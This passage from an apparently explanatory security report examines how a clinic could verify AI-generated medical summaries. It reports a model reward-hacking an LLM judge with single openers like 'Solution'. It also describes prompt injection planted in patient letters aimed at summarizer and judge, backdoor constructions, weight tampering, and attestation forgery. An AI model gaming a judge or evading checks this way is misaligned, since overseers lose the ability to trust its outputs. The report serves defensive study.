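The clinic needs to check free text, so it would more likely use a language model as a judge. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a weakness in such judges by accident. They were training a model to answer questions, with a judge that compared each answer with a reference solution and rewarded matches. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had learned to write only an opener, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

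Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to questions from five test sets. None of the strings answers a question, so every "yes" from the judge is a false pass. The table gives the percentage of false passes on a test set that covers many subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten strings | Worst string |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 |
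| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and their false-pass rates vary widely. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives rates as high as 80% to 90% and includes the proprietary models among those affected. The rates above for GPT-o1 and Claude 4 are far lower. The problem was clearly severe for some widely used open models, but the figures don't show that it was severe for every judge.

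Removing the question from the judge's prompt reliably helped, but asking the judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not. Zhao and colleagues also retrained two judges on 20,000 extra examples, each the first sentence of a solution, labeled "no". After that, neither judge passed any string more than 0.2% of the time on the mixed-subject test set. On a second set of open-ended questions, the larger judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. The smaller judge's agreement with human graders remained high, so it had not learned to reject everything.

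A defence against known strings may not stop new ones. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) replaces the hand-picked list with an automatic search for short strings to which the judge assigns high probability. In tests on six open-weight judges and several datasets, these strings caused false passes more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 judge-dataset combinations. The ten hand-picked strings caused them 54% to 72% of the time.

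In these experiments the attacker supplies the whole answer. The clinic's patient doesn't write the summary, but he can still influence the judge through the generator. The survey describes an attack that instructs a model to scatter emojis through its output, which disrupts how a judge splits the text into tokens and can bias its verdict towards "harmless". The patient can also reach the judge directly, because a judge that compares a summary with the file has to read the file too. The same letter can then contain one instruction for the summarizer and another for the judge.

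A simple rule that rejects very short summaries would stop a lone colon. A cryptographic proof that the judge ran correctly would not help, because it would only confirm that the committed judge output "yes".

### What Proof-Carrying Certificates prove

Koomullil's design tries to separate the part of an output check that software can prove from the part that depends on a model's judgment. It uses Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a small core program that checks every step of a proof. The proofs cover the calculations made after other models have broken the language model's answer into pieces and scored them, but not the language model itself.

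For a summary, a second language model splits the text into separate claims and gives each a weight. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports or contradicts another, then compares each claim with the source. It produces three scores, for support, contradiction and neither, which add up to 1. A claim counts as supported if its support score reaches a threshold and its contradiction score doesn't. In the opposite case it counts as contradicted. If both scores reach their thresholds, the claim is contested, and if neither does, it is unknown. The system releases the summary only if

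W⁺ ≥ θ_e and W⁻ + W^± ≤ θ_r

where W⁺, W⁻ and W^± are the shares of total weight that belong to supported, contradicted and contested claims.

Lean checks that the scores add up, that each status follows from the scores, that the totals are right and that the decision obeys the rule. These checks prove that the system never releases a summary whose share of contradicted and contested claims exceeds θ_r. If the summary gives 50 mg of warfarin where the file has 5 mg, the gate works only if the entailment model detects the contradiction. If the model scores the claim as supported, Lean still certifies the calculation. Koomullil explicitly assumes that the entailment model is correct, so an auditor can see that the guarantee depends on it.

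| Part of the design | What Lean checks | What stays an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the source | Statuses, totals and the release rule | The entailment model scored each claim correctly, and the splitting step kept every claim |
| Stability under rewording | The limit on how far similarity can move | The listed rewordings keep the meaning |
| Agent actions | Each action meets its written conditions | The conditions capture what is safe |

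The patient's hidden line gets past the support check without causing an error in the entailment model, because the check covers only claims that appear in the summary. If the summary omits opioids and gets everything else right, every claim in it has support, W⁺ is 100%, and Lean certifies the result. Koomullil assigns defense against prompt injection to a different component, which would label each piece of text by its role and prevent retrieved documents from acting as instructions. That component exists as a written description, not as compiled Lean code.

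The choice of θ_r leaves another gap. Koomullil's main test sets it at 5%. In a summary with 25 equally weighted claims, one contradicted dose makes up 4% of the total weight, so the gate would release the summary. The certificate would record the contradiction, and a hospital could apply a stricter rule afterwards. Koomullil's sample policy for clinical use allows only 1%.

In that test, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the gate caught all 264 altered answers and blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered ones. A much simpler method, which blocks an answer when the entailment model finds a strong contradiction, caught 97.7% and blocked 4.4%. The perfect score is partly due to how Koomullil chose the cases. The test kept only alterations that at least two of three language models considered contradictions, and one of the three, GPT-5, also served as the entailment model.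 The test therefore shows that the gate catches contradictions that strong models recognize, but it included no text crafted to deceive the entailment model.

The setting that produced these results also weakens the gate's ability to detect conflicting sources. Koomullil joined all the passages together and scored each claim against the combined text, with both thresholds at 0.5. Because the three scores add up to 1, a claim can be labeled contested only if support and contradiction are each exactly 0.5. If a forged letter gives one warfarin dose and the clinic's own list gives another, the entailment model can't give both support and contradiction high scores, so the gate will almost never report the conflict. Scoring each passage separately would let the gate detect such conflicts, but it raised the share of blocked honest answers to 35%.

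### Inputs that leave an honest answer without a record

An attacker may only want to prevent verification. If the clinic's software discards any summary without a valid record, an attacker who can make genuine records fail verification can disrupt the clinic or push its staff to work around the check.

Output checkers are the easiest target because they already reject some unaltered answers. Koomullil's sample clinical policy requires support for 95% of a summary's weight, and at that setting the gate blocked 22.7% of the unaltered answers in the test. If the gate scores passages separately, an attacker could cause more rejections by planting a contradiction. For example, if the hospital record lists a penicillin allergy and a forged letter contains the phrase "no known allergies", the allergy claim becomes contested. With θ_r at zero, that alone blocks the whole summary.

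Koomullil avoids such total refusals by letting the system release the heaviest set of claims that passes every rule and log the ones it drops. Under a rule that admits only supported claims, the forged letter would then remove the allergy from an otherwise certified summary. The log would list the omission, but the clinic would need to show dropped claims to the doctor. Koomullil's worked example includes a useful safeguard that prevents the system from recommending a drug unless the claim about allergies has support.

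Robustness verifiers have a similar weakness near the boundary between classes. Randomized smoothing abstains there, and Jia and Rinard found that MIPVerify's solver often became extremely slow as their images approached the limit of what it would accept. An attacker who can move an input near that boundary may cause a refusal or a timeout without changing the label.

Proofs of the computation can fail for honest providers too. FlashProve-Next is designed to keep such failures to about one response in a million, but a low failure rate on ordinary prompts would not by itself protect against prompts chosen to cause them. Two weak points seem plausible. Fixed-point systems can represent only a limited range of values, so an input that drives an activation outside that range could make the computation unprovable. Where the verifier repeats the run on other hardware, a prompt that gives two candidate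 tokens nearly equal scores could let small rounding differences determine which is chosen. Allen and colleagues note that proving long inputs still takes a lot of computation, so someone could also delay the record, without exploiting any flaw, by padding a file with hundreds of pages.

The clinic can limit the damage by treating a missing record as a distinct outcome. A doctor could still see the text, with a clear note that verification failed and why. Staff could also track which senders' documents cause failures. If they switched the check off whenever it became inconvenient, an attacker could get verification disabled as well as cause delays.

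### Accepting only documents authenticated at source

Allen and colleagues propose restricting what can enter the pipeline. In their design, Protected Pipelines, the patient logs in to the hospital's website through software called an oracle. The oracle proves to the receiving system that the document came from that site and that nobody changed it on the way. The hospital doesn't have to alter its servers. The model then runs inside protected hardware, which attests to the sources and the software it used.

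This would stop the white line in the PDF, since the altered letter would no longer match what the hospital's site delivered. It would also stop a letter that someone had invented. Because logging in ties each request to a real account, the clinic could limit how many documents one person submits, which would make it harder to try variants until one works. None of these protections depends on the model recognizing an attack.

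Authentication establishes where a document came from, but a genuine document can still mislead. Allen and colleagues give the example of a social media platform, where the site is authentic but its users write the posts. Similarly, if a hospital portal lets patients type a message or a reason for a visit into the record, an instruction placed there will arrive with valid proof of its source. A bank statement may reproduce the note that a stranger attached to a small payment, and a doctor may have recorded in good faith a history that the patient made up.

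The patient who wants opioids could also mislead the clinic without planting anything, by sending three authentic letters and leaving out the fourth. Allen and colleagues' design allows this because it lets people share only part of a record to protect their privacy. To prevent it, the clinic would have to specify which records it needs, such as every prescription from the past two years, and have the oracle prove that the set is complete. Even then, the clinic would miss prescriptions from any hospital it didn't ask.

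Requiring authentication can also exclude accurate information. A handwritten note from a small practice with no online portal may be accurate and urgent, but a strict pipeline would reject it. Allen and colleagues expect authenticated sources to give attackers fewer opportunities, but they list measuring that effect as an open research question and think the answer will differ from one field to another.

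## What does it prove that the weights match a commitment?

Checking where documents come from won't protect the clinic if someone has altered the model that reads them. Comparing the weights with Com(W), the commitment to them, detects some tampering, depending on when it happens. If an attacker altered the weights before they were hashed, they still match. If an attacker changes the stored file later, it no longer matches, unless the attacker can also replace the hash. If an attacker changes the weights in a graphics processor's memory after the last check, the file and its hash stay intact, so the comparison doesn't detect the change.

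### A large model that does a small model's work

Suppose the clinic moves to a closed model because the provider advertises it as much larger. The provider publishes the architecture and a commitment but keeps the weights secret, and produces a zero-knowledge proof when a customer asks. Gong and colleagues show that such a provider can fill a large architecture with weights that make it compute exactly what a small model computes. They call this the Hollow-LLM attack.

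It works because of how a transformer, the design behind most language models, passes values from layer to layer. A layer doesn't replace its input. It calculates a correction and adds it:

x → x + F(LN(x))

Here x is the list of activations that enters the layer, LN rescales the list to a standard mean and spread, and F is the calculation that uses the layer's weights. If those weights are all zero, F gives zero and x leaves the layer unchanged. A provider with a 6-layer model can therefore append six layers of zeros, declare twelve, and run only the first six for customers. When an auditor asks for a proof, the provider completes the execution trace by copying x through the other six, and every equation in the proof holds.

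The attack can also make a model look wider by giving each layer several identical copies of the activations. Copying a list doesn't change its mean or spread, so the rescaling step treats every copy alike, and the last step can average the copies. This version fails if the model marks each token's position with an older, fixed formula, because the verifier recomputes those values for the wide model and finds that they aren't copies. Many recent models mark positions in other ways.

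Gong and colleagues tested both tricks together on a small transformer. It had 6 layers and 512 activations per token, but they declared it as having 12 layers and 1,024 activations per token. The times below are relative to the small model.

| | Small model | Small model declared as large | Honest large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the prompt | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Time to generate text | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
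| Time to produce a proof | 1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Size of the proof | 45.6 KB | 88.3 KB | 88.3 KB |

The cheat takes about 58% less time to read the prompt and 68% less time to generate text than honestly running the large model. It saves nothing on proofs, which take far more computation than answers, so a provider that had to prove every response would use almost as much computation as an honest one. The cheat is therefore worthwhile only if customers rarely ask for proofs. The experiment used short prompts of 64 tokens on a desktop processor, so the savings could differ for a model with 70 billion weights on graphics processors.

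The attack doesn't break the proof system. The provider correctly claims that the committed weights, in the declared architecture, turn x into y. But this isn't evidence of how much computing the provider did. Gong and colleagues found that mistake in a glossary from Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets. The glossary describes such a certificate as containing the model's size and confirming that a computation took place.

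A provider's motive for exaggerating a model's size is less clear. The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2026 security conference pointed out that many customers judge a model by its answers, not its parameter count. Customers might notice a large exaggeration from the quality of those answers, and a small one might earn the provider little. Gong and colleagues reply that even modest savings add up across a large service, but they didn't test how easily customers would notice.

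The harm to the clinic would mostly be financial. It would have paid for a bigger model than it got, but its test on the 500 old files would still apply, because the commitment stops the provider from changing the weights afterwards.

The simplest remedy, available for open-weight models, is to compare Com(W) with the hash of the published file. A hollow copy won't match, which is why Gong and colleagues leave this case out of their attack.

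Closed models are harder to check. A provider could prove that its weight matrices aren't all zero, but this requires an extra proof for every matrix, and a cheating provider might find non-zero weights that still do no useful work. Auditors could instead send surprise questions, or ask the provider to disable parts of the model and see whether the answers change. With protected hardware, if the attested software really runs all twelve layers, the provider still has to do the computation on zeros and saves nothing, although the answers still come from six layers. The provider could also let an auditor inspect the weights in confidence and sign the commitment.

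### Backdoors that an inspector can't find

An auditor who could read the weights would spot six layers of zeros almost immediately. A backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output when the input contains a secret trigger, can be much harder to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models no practical search will find one. They consider a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier.

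Their first construction works for any classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether certain details of the input form a valid digital signature. Ordinary inputs almost never do, so the classifier behaves normally. The trainer holds the signing key and can slightly adjust any input to make the signature valid, which switches the label. Without the key, finding such an input would mean forging a signature. So if secure signatures exist, a tester who can only send queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the clean and backdoored classifiers disagree, but someone who reads the model's code could see the signature check.

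The second construction hides the backdoor even from a reader with the full weights and the training data, but it covers fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which draws one layer of weights at random and trains only the layer above it. The dishonest trainer follows this method on the real data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret direction built in. Moving an input a little in that direction flips its label. To tell these weights from honestly drawn ones, an inspector would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The paper also gives a version for a simple kind of network with random weights, under a different hardness assumption.

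Neither of the constructions that survive a full inspection covers a large language model trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to models that their maker has scrambled with cryptographic obfuscation. This obfuscation is far too slow for models of practical size, and a clinic should be suspicious of any supplier that delivers scrambled weights.

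Another defense is to try to make the backdoor harmless without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that this can work if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as being close to a linear function. The defender queries the model on random related inputs and combines the results, so the input with the trigger never reaches the model. This result doesn't cover medical summaries, because they have no such pattern.

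These results show that a matching commitment doesn't rule out a backdoor, even if the clinic uses an open-weight model. Thousands of people may get the same hash from a published file that contains a backdoor none of them can find. A proof that the developer ran the training program correctly wouldn't rule out the second construction either, unless it also showed that the random numbers came from a source the developer couldn't influence.

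### Replacing the file and the evidence together

A trustworthy set of weights still has to stay unchanged on disk. Dhekne's Modelstamp records the model's hash and software versions in a small manifest file next to the model. The owner can also add an authentication code, which Modelstamp calculates from the manifest and a secret key shared with whoever will load the model.

Dhekne tried eight kinds of tampering. "Signed" in the table means that the manifest carries an authentication code.

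| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes the model and leaves the manifest alone | Rejected, because the hash doesn't match |
| Changes the hash in an unsigned manifest | Rejected, because the hash doesn't match |
| Replaces a signed model and manifest with an unsigned pair | Rejected, because the verifier requires a code |
| Signs a replacement with a key the verifier doesn't trust | Rejected |
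| Replaces both the model and its unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Edits the description of the model in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Signs a replacement with the shared key | Accepted |
| Restores an older model with its own signed manifest | Accepted |

Dhekne had predicted all eight results. The tests used simple Python objects and checked whether the program behaves as designed, so four acceptances out of eight don't mean that the tool catches half of real attacks.

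A common mistake is to download the weights and an unsigned hash from the same server. An intruder on that server can change both, and the check will still pass. The clinic's auditor avoids this by getting the hash from another source, ideally directly from the developer, and doesn't need a key to make the comparison.

Public-key signatures remove the shared key's weakness, since people who can check a model can't also sign one. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a specification for signing models this way, and tools from the related Sigstore project let users check a signature after downloading a model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, argue that most current signing methods assume a single signer, although one company may train a model, another fine-tune it and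 a third compress it. They add that these methods treat the model as one object, so changing a few weights means signing the whole model again.

Public-key signatures don't detect rollback, the restoration of an older version that was once valid. Suppose the developer finds that version 1 of the clinic's model sometimes confuses micrograms with milligrams, and fixes the problem in version 2. An intruder could put version 1 back on the provider's disk with its original signature, without forging anything. To detect this, the verifier needs information beyond the model and its signature. Dhekne suggests a trusted record of the current version, a counter that can only increase, timestamps from a trusted authority, or a public log. The clinic could also reject version 1 by requiring the exact hash of version 2, but it would have to update the required hash every time it approved a new release.

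A thief who steals the developer's private key can sign a malicious version that passes every signature check. Revoking the key helps only after somebody discovers the theft. A public log of signatures can speed up discovery if the developer monitors it for signatures it didn't make. A clinic that insists on a particular hash is safer, since a stolen key can't make different weights produce the same hash, and the thief would have to persuade the clinic to approve an update.

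Modelstamp's comparison of software versions would do little for the clinic. In 14 tests, it worked as Dhekne intended, reporting relevant changes and ignoring irrelevant ones. But it tracks nine Python packages used mainly for traditional machine learning, such as scikit-learn, and doesn't fully cover graphics drivers or the software that runs programs on graphics processors. By default, a changed package triggers only a warning, and the model still loads.

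The time to hash a file is roughly proportional to its size. Modelstamp processed about 307 mebibytes per second, so a 140-gigabyte model would take a little over seven minutes. Delays like this encourage operators to check a file once and trust it from then on.

### Changing the weights between the check and the first answer

A program may hash the weights, approve them, and then read the file from disk a second time to load them. If an attacker swaps the file between the two reads, the program loads weights it never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It matters most when the clinic's provider rents machines, because whoever controls the host may also control the disk.

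Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models in protected hardware, closes the gap by checking every read. Its tool, Modelwrap, puts the weights on a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over the image's 4-kilobyte blocks. dm-verity, a standard part of the Linux kernel, then hashes each block as the serving software reads it and follows the tree up to the root. If a block doesn't match, the software gets a read error instead of the data.

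The attacker must also be unable to change the root. Tinfoil passes it to the kernel as a start-up setting, which the processor includes in its attestation. The attestation happens before the weights load, but it shows that the machine started with a particular root and software that enforces it. For an open model, the clinic's auditor can download the same release, build the image and compare roots. If the model is closed, customers can use the root to check that the weights haven't changed since they last looked.

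Tinfoil's own benchmarks suggest that this is practical. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the image, or about 1.1 gigabytes for a 140-gigabyte model. The provider has to build the image once per release, which took 4 minutes and 5 seconds for a 183-gigabyte model and 13 minutes and 25 seconds for a 554-gigabyte one. Verification made loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but loading happens only when the server starts. After that, generation ran at full speed because the weights were in the graphics processor's memory and were no longer read from disk. For the same reason, dm-verity can't detect any change to the weights after they are loaded.

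Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, want to hash the weights on the graphics processor. The main processor usually hashes them before sending them to the graphics processor, so an attacker with access to the connection between the two, or to the graphics processor's memory, could alter the weights after they are hashed. Hashing them where the computation happens would remove this opportunity. It would also make repeated checks practical, since the graphics processor can read its own memory much faster than the main processor can.

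They say that a graphics processor could check a 100-gigabyte model in seconds, while the main processor needs minutes. Their bandwidth figures make this plausible. A connection that carries 32 gigabytes per second delivers 100 gigabytes in just over three seconds, and memory that supplies 3 terabytes per second could allow a repeat check in a small fraction of a second if the hashing kept up. Their claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte can hold only for weights already in the graphics processor's memory, because the transfer alone takes about 31 milliseconds per gigabyte.

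Fast hashing alone doesn't make the result trustworthy, because someone who controls the host could report a match that never happened. Spoczynski and Melara say tamper-proof verification will have to wait for TDX Connect, Intel's planned extension of its protected area to attached devices. Their example loader for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also opens the file once to hash it and again to load the model, so an attacker could change the file in between, which the design is supposed to prevent.

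The same weakness affects the programs that run on the graphics processor. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) note in *WarpGuard* that existing checks run when these programs load and guarantee little about what the programs do afterwards. If the weights were right but a program had been hijacked, the clinic would still get the wrong summary.

### Flipping bits in the graphics processor's memory

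An attacker may be able to change weights in memory without permission to write to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads one row, charge can leak from neighbouring rows until a bit there changes. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a separate graphics card, in *GPUHammer*. Their attacker is another customer renting time on the same card, with no special privileges. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, they found eight bit flips after testing four sections of memory for about 30 hours each. They found none on an A100, a data-centre card with a different type of memory, or on a laptop RTX 3080. They had turned off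 error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair small errors.

One bit flip was enough to ruin a model. The five image classifiers tested stored each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for its digits. Turning the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. That was the worst result of 50 attempts, each on a different weight, but with one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average. Two other flips changed the digits instead of the exponent and had almost no effect.

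Such an attack probably wouldn't harm a patient, because a language model damaged this badly is likely to write nonsense that any doctor would notice. Changing only a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg would require flipping particular bits, and the GPUHammer experiments didn't test anything so precise. With only eight vulnerable bits, an attacker would also have few flips to choose from.

Two papers from 2026 make precise tampering more realistic. *GPUBreach* targets the card's page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. On an RTX A6000, an attacker's program can corrupt its own entries in these tables to gain read and write access to all of the card's memory. It could then edit chosen weights directly and restore them after the clinic's request.

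The other paper, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), reports about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the RTX A6000, compared with 16 in the GPUHammer tests, and about 378,000 on an RTX A5000. Two other NVIDIA workstation cards had more than 70,000 each. These counts also come from cards with error correction off.

NVIDIA confirmed the original problem after the researchers reported it in January 2025, and it recommends turning on error correction. GPUHammer found that this slows machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10% and uses about 6.5% of its memory. Error correction repairs one wrong bit in a small block of data and detects two, but if three are wrong, the card may change the block to another wrong value without reporting an error.

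Error correction was good protection while flips were rare. Across the four cards in the GPUThor tests, Lin and colleagues found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. They then turned on error correction on the A6000 and caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stopped every program on the card until someone reset the card, and recovery in a cloud service can take up to 20 minutes. They also gained full control of the machine with error correction on, partly because corrupted data stays usable for about 10 milliseconds before the card shuts down. They told NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

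Error correction still helps because it blocks the weaker attacks and counts the errors it repairs, so the provider could notice an attack from a sudden rise in that count. Not sharing the card protects better against other customers. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode gives a whole card to one protected virtual machine, so another customer's program can't share the memory that holds the weights. Lin and colleagues say this stops the GPUHammer attack, though they didn't test whether other forms of Rowhammer would work in that mode.

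A dishonest provider doesn't need Rowhammer because it can write new weights directly into memory. Rechecking the memory can catch either kind of tampering, but only if the change is still there at the time. Spoczynski and Melara's sample monitoring command repeats the check every 30 seconds, which leaves enough time between checks to alter the weights, generate one short summary, and restore them.

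Checking each response avoids this timing problem. If the provider's weights were corrupt, an auditor who repeats the computation with a clean copy will get different activations, and often different tokens. The auditor can detect the corruption only if the difference exceeds the tolerance. A zero-knowledge proof is stricter, since a provider can't honestly prove that an answer came from the committed weights if it came from altered ones.

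The table matches each moment of tampering with the checks that can notice it.

| When and how the weights change | Checks that can notice | Checks that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before the commitment: layers that do nothing | Comparison with published weights, or private inspection | Any proof against the provider's own commitment |
| Before the commitment: a planted backdoor | No general method; an output checker may catch a particular bad answer | Hashes, signatures, re-execution and proofs |
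| In storage: the model file only | Hash, signature or verified disk | Attestation that doesn't cover the weights |
| In storage: the model and its unsigned manifest | A required signature, or a hash from another source | A hash stored next to the model |
| In storage: an older signed version | A record of the current version, or the exact hash of the approved one | The signature |
| In storage: a new version signed with a stolen key | The exact hash of the approved version; a public log, if the owner watches it | The signature |
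| Between the check and loading | A verified disk, or a trusted hash on the graphics processor | A signature check after downloading |
| In the graphics processor's memory | Error correction for small faults, a repeated hash while the change lasts, re-execution with clean weights, or a proof against the commitment | Signatures, verified disks and attestation at start-up |

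## Can a hardware attestation be forged or borrowed?

Tinfoil's verified disk helps the clinic only if the attestation that contains the disk's Merkle root is genuine and comes from the machine that reads the patient's file. An attacker who steals the right signing key can forge an attestation. Without that key, the attacker may still be able to borrow a genuine attestation by showing the clinic one from a properly protected machine while the file goes to a different machine. Researchers have published both kinds of attack since 2025.

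### From the chipmaker's key to the clinic's check

Chantasantitam and colleagues describe how Intel's TDX technology, which protects a whole virtual machine, produces an attestation. When the virtual machine starts, an Intel module hashes its software. The virtual machine can later request a report containing this hash and data that the virtual machine supplies, such as the clinic's nonce. The processor adds an authentication code computed with a key that software can't read. A separate Intel program, the quoting enclave, checks the authentication code and signs the report so that outsiders can verify it. The signed report is called a quote.

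The clinic accepts the quote because a chain of certificates links it to Intel. Intel certifies a key that belongs to one processor. That key certifies the quoting enclave's key, which signs the quote. The clinic's software follows the signatures back to Intel's published root certificate, checks the nonce, and compares the software hash with the one it expects. It also checks whether the processor has Intel's latest security updates (status "UpToDate"). Anyone who obtains the processor's key can sign a quote with any hashes, on any computer.

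Even a genuine quote covers only what the system measured. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits advises developers to measure all critical data and never to trust the rest. For example, the host computer supplies each virtual machine with hardware description tables, which can contain code that runs with access to protected memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an assessment of the large cloud services, reports that Google's cloud published no signed reference values for these tables. A customer there could verify the quote and still not know that the host had inserted malicious code. This attack, called BadAML, requires neither a stolen key nor physical access to the machine.

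Most of the computation for the clinic's summary happens on a graphics processor, which requires separate evidence. Intel (2026) describes the procedure in its documentation for Trust Authority, a service that checks attestations for customers. The protected virtual machine and the graphics processor first exchange keys and set up an encrypted channel. The graphics processor then supplies signed evidence of its firmware and configuration. Intel's service checks the virtual machine's quote and forwards the graphics processor's evidence to NVIDIA, which compares it with a list of reference hashes. The customer receives one token with both results.

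A sample token shows, among other things, that debugging is off, the nonce matches, and the certificates have not been revoked. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service normally issues no token, so an outage can leave a legitimate summary without a record. More importantly for an attacker, the clinic relies on the protected virtual machine to set up the channel to the graphics processor and control what passes through it. If an attacker can forge the virtual machine's quote, genuine evidence from a graphics processor no longer shows that the processor did the clinic's work.

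### What PAL\*M attests about a model and its run

An ordinary quote identifies the software that started, but not the summary it later wrote. PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues built on TDX and an NVIDIA H100, links the two. For a single response, it hashes the prompt, the weights, the tokenizer and the response, and includes the hashes in the report with the clinic's nonce and the graphics processor's token. For a chat session, it also hashes the earlier messages. PAL\*M's definition has no separate entry for sampling settings, so the clinic would want the measured software to keep them constant.

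PAL\*M can also attest to how a model was made. A provider can obtain quotes showing that it trained a model on a certain dataset, fine-tuned or quantised it, and measured its accuracy on a test. Each quote contains the hashes of the inputs and outputs, so a verifier can link the quotes. One quote might show that fine-tuning turned model A into model B, a second that B reached a certain score, and a third that B wrote the summary.

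Training data poses a difficulty because it often doesn't fit into protected memory. It stays on an ordinary disk, where the host can alter it, and the training program reads the records in random order. A normal hash would change with that order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record with its index number at the moment of reading, and multiplies the results:

H(D) = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) (mod q)

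Here dᵢ is the i-th record, ‖ joins the record to its number, and q is a large prime. The product is the same in any order, but it changes if the host alters a record or supplies record 7 when the program requested record 3.

PAL\*M added about 29 seconds to a run with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, whether the run was a single prompt or a session of 50 prompts, because nearly all of that time went on hashing the weights. The single prompt took 43 seconds instead of 15, and the session took 256 instead of 227. A clinic that asked for a quote with every summary would therefore wait much longer than one that asked for a single quote covering a morning's work.

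Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Tamarin found none, but the model represents the virtual machine and its graphics processor as one trusted unit and leaves out the case where someone reassigns the graphics processor.

### Recovering an attestation key for under $1,000

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company showed in *TEE.fail* that an attacker can extract the keys that attestation depends on from Intel's server processors. They used an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. They built their setup for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

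The processor encrypts everything it writes to protected memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore see when a value recurs, even without being able to read it. While a program signs something, the pattern of recurring values depends on its secret key, and a recording of one signing operation was enough to recover that key.

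Intel's earlier protected memory for personal computers avoided this weakness by mixing in a value that changed with every write, so ciphertexts didn't repeat (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Intel dropped this value when it moved the technology to servers and raised the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. It also dropped protection against altered or replayed memory contents.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's certification key from machines with UpToDate status, which let them sign quotes for software that had no hardware protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that one forged quote passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsensical. The researchers also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected language-model interface that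 passed both the Intel and NVIDIA checks.

If the clinic's provider did this, it could read every patient's file, run a cheaper model and still send a quote with the right hashes for the prompt, weights and response. PAL\*M's measurements wouldn't help, because the provider could fill in the expected values without running PAL\*M.

Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from a program running in a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it doesn't stop an interposer from reading the electrical signals. The program's key is not the one that signs AMD's attestations, so the experiment showed that secrets inside the machine can be exposed, but not that AMD attestations can be forged.

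Two related attacks came out shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, from the same researchers, used a similar method on older processors and recovered a key in under 45 minutes, compared with about 15 for TEE.fail. Battering RAM extracted secrets using an interposer that makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory. Intel says both affected its third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. TEE.fail extended such attacks to DDR5, the current type.

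All three attacks require someone to open the machine, and in TEE.fail the attacker also controlled its operating system. Neither an outsider on the internet nor another customer of the same cloud can do this. But a forger needs physical access to only one genuine processor, and could buy one. A provider could therefore sign quotes with a key taken from a server it keeps elsewhere, even if the data centre it claims to use is guarded.

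### Are physical attacks the chipmaker's problem?

In *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice dated the day of the disclosure, Intel repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware update. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change how existing processors encrypt memory. An affected machine can therefore keep its UpToDate status. Neither WireTap nor TEE.fail received a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known security flaw, so a clinic searching CVE listings would not find either attack.

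The vendors have a reasonable case. They had already stated in their documentation that the technology doesn't fully protect against someone with physical access, and they designed it for data centres whose operators provide physical security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's sites, with comparable security at Amazon's and Microsoft's. Installing an interposer there would probably require several people to cooperate or knowingly ignore it.

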